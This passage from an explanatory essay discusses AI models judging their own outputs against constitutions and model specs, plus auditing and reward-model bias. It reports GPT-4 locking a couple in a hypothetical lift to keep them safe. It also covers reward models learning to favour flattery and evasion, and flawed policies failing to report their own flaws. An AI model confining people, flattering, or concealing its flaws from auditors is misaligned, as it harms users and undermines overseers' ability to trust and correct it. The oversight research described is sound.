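One reply to the argument is that a developer can write down a standard for the judge to use instead of its own. *Living constitutions* (2026) points out that people can read, cite and argue with the resulting document. Its principles come from outside the model's weights, which challenges the third claim. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the model still has to interpret a vague principle. An instruction to be "just" doesn't specify what justice requires, and a judge with flawed values may interpret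 it badly.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm. When told about a virus and a lockdown, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

In one experiment, five open models applied 56 rules, adapted from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude, to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. Part of this disagreement probably comes from the adaptation. The original principles were for choosing the better of two answers, while the adapted rules set requirements that are hard to apply to, say,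 a request for computer code.

Stronger models also disagree about whether answers comply with a detailed document. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published Model Spec. Claude found problems with 48.1% of the answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini with 36.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

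In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the outline because it contained nothing false, while Claude rejected it because it considered leaving out established science inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements were differences of interpretation like this one, not oversights. In some scenarios, no answer could satisfy two of the principles at once, such as assuming good intentions and avoiding harm. The scenarios forced choices between competing values, so agreement is presumably higher on ordinary requests.

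Claude and o3 agreed on 68% of the answers. If the Model Spec has one correct reading in each case, at least one judge was wrong on the other 32%. Agreement doesn't prove that either judge found the reading OpenAI intended. To reduce disagreement, He and colleagues tried telling every judge how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually worked on the five most disputed rules, but judges can agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule would reject.

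*Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes adding human decisions on concrete cases from varied cultures and contexts. These decisions provide an independent signal only about flaws that the cases expose. If a flaw affects one prompt in a thousand, a random set of 200 cases has an 82% chance of missing it. Choosing cases where judges disagree would help with disputed principles, but not with a flaw that the judges share.

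Another reply is that training may improve the model's understanding of the principles, so that a judge updated along with it corrects its earlier misreadings. This could work if the judge misunderstands the principles, but not if it can explain what honesty requires and still rewards encouraging answers over honest ones. A developer could test the idea by keeping some cases that humans have already decided out of training and checking whether the judge's verdicts on them improve.

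### Are human labels any safer?

Human annotators have flawed standards too. They disagree with each other, and they can reward evasive answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. They may also prefer answers that flatter them or share their opinions, and a reward model trained on those preferences learns to give flattering answers higher scores.

An external reward model's values don't come only from its annotators either. Most reward models, including InstructGPT's, start out as language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that their values differ systematically depending on whether the starting model was Llama or Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A reward model built from the policy's own base model may therefore share some of the policy's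 flaws, even though it was trained on human labels.

Human annotation has an advantage because a developer can recruit different people. If doctors, patients and crowdworkers rank the same medical answers differently, their disagreement shows that someone has to make a choice about values. Sampling more judgments from one model can't replace asking different people. Self-judgment may also preserve the annotators' faults. A model that learned to flatter from human ratings can keep favoring flattery when it judges its own answers.

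### What a separate reward source gives an auditor

An auditor checking a policy for a particular flaw learns little from the policy's own approval. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the flaw is present, and a policy with the flaw would fail to report it 90% of the time when judging itself. If the policy reports no flaw, the chance falls only to 18%. If an independent evaluator would miss the flaw 30% of the time and reports none, the chance falls to 7%. Both figures assume no false alarms. The independent evaluator helps because its errors differ from the policy's, not because it is a separate network.

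The auditor can also examine human preference data. They can check whether flattering answers won more often than honest ones, ask other people to label the same pairs, and train a new reward model without the suspect labels. A developer can record a self-judge's verdicts too, and a frozen judge will reproduce them under the same settings, but deciding which verdicts were wrong requires a standard from outside the judge.

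Kim and Choi propose a check that can be run before training. The auditor gives the judge a named disposition and its opposite, then compares its scores on the policy's own answers. In their tests of rudeness, harshness and persuasion, this comparison identified the combinations in which the disposition did not transfer to the policy. An average of the policy's behaviour would be a poor substitute, because the hidden preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect. However, the check only covers dispositions the auditor thinks to test.

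A developer can keep self-judgment as the reward and still check it independently by having people or unrelated models assess a sample of the pairs that the policy judged. The pairs on which they disagree with the policy are the most useful part of that sample. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which trained policies on the combined verdicts of several models, warns that discarding answers on which judges disagree may remove cases where only one judge noticed a safety problem.
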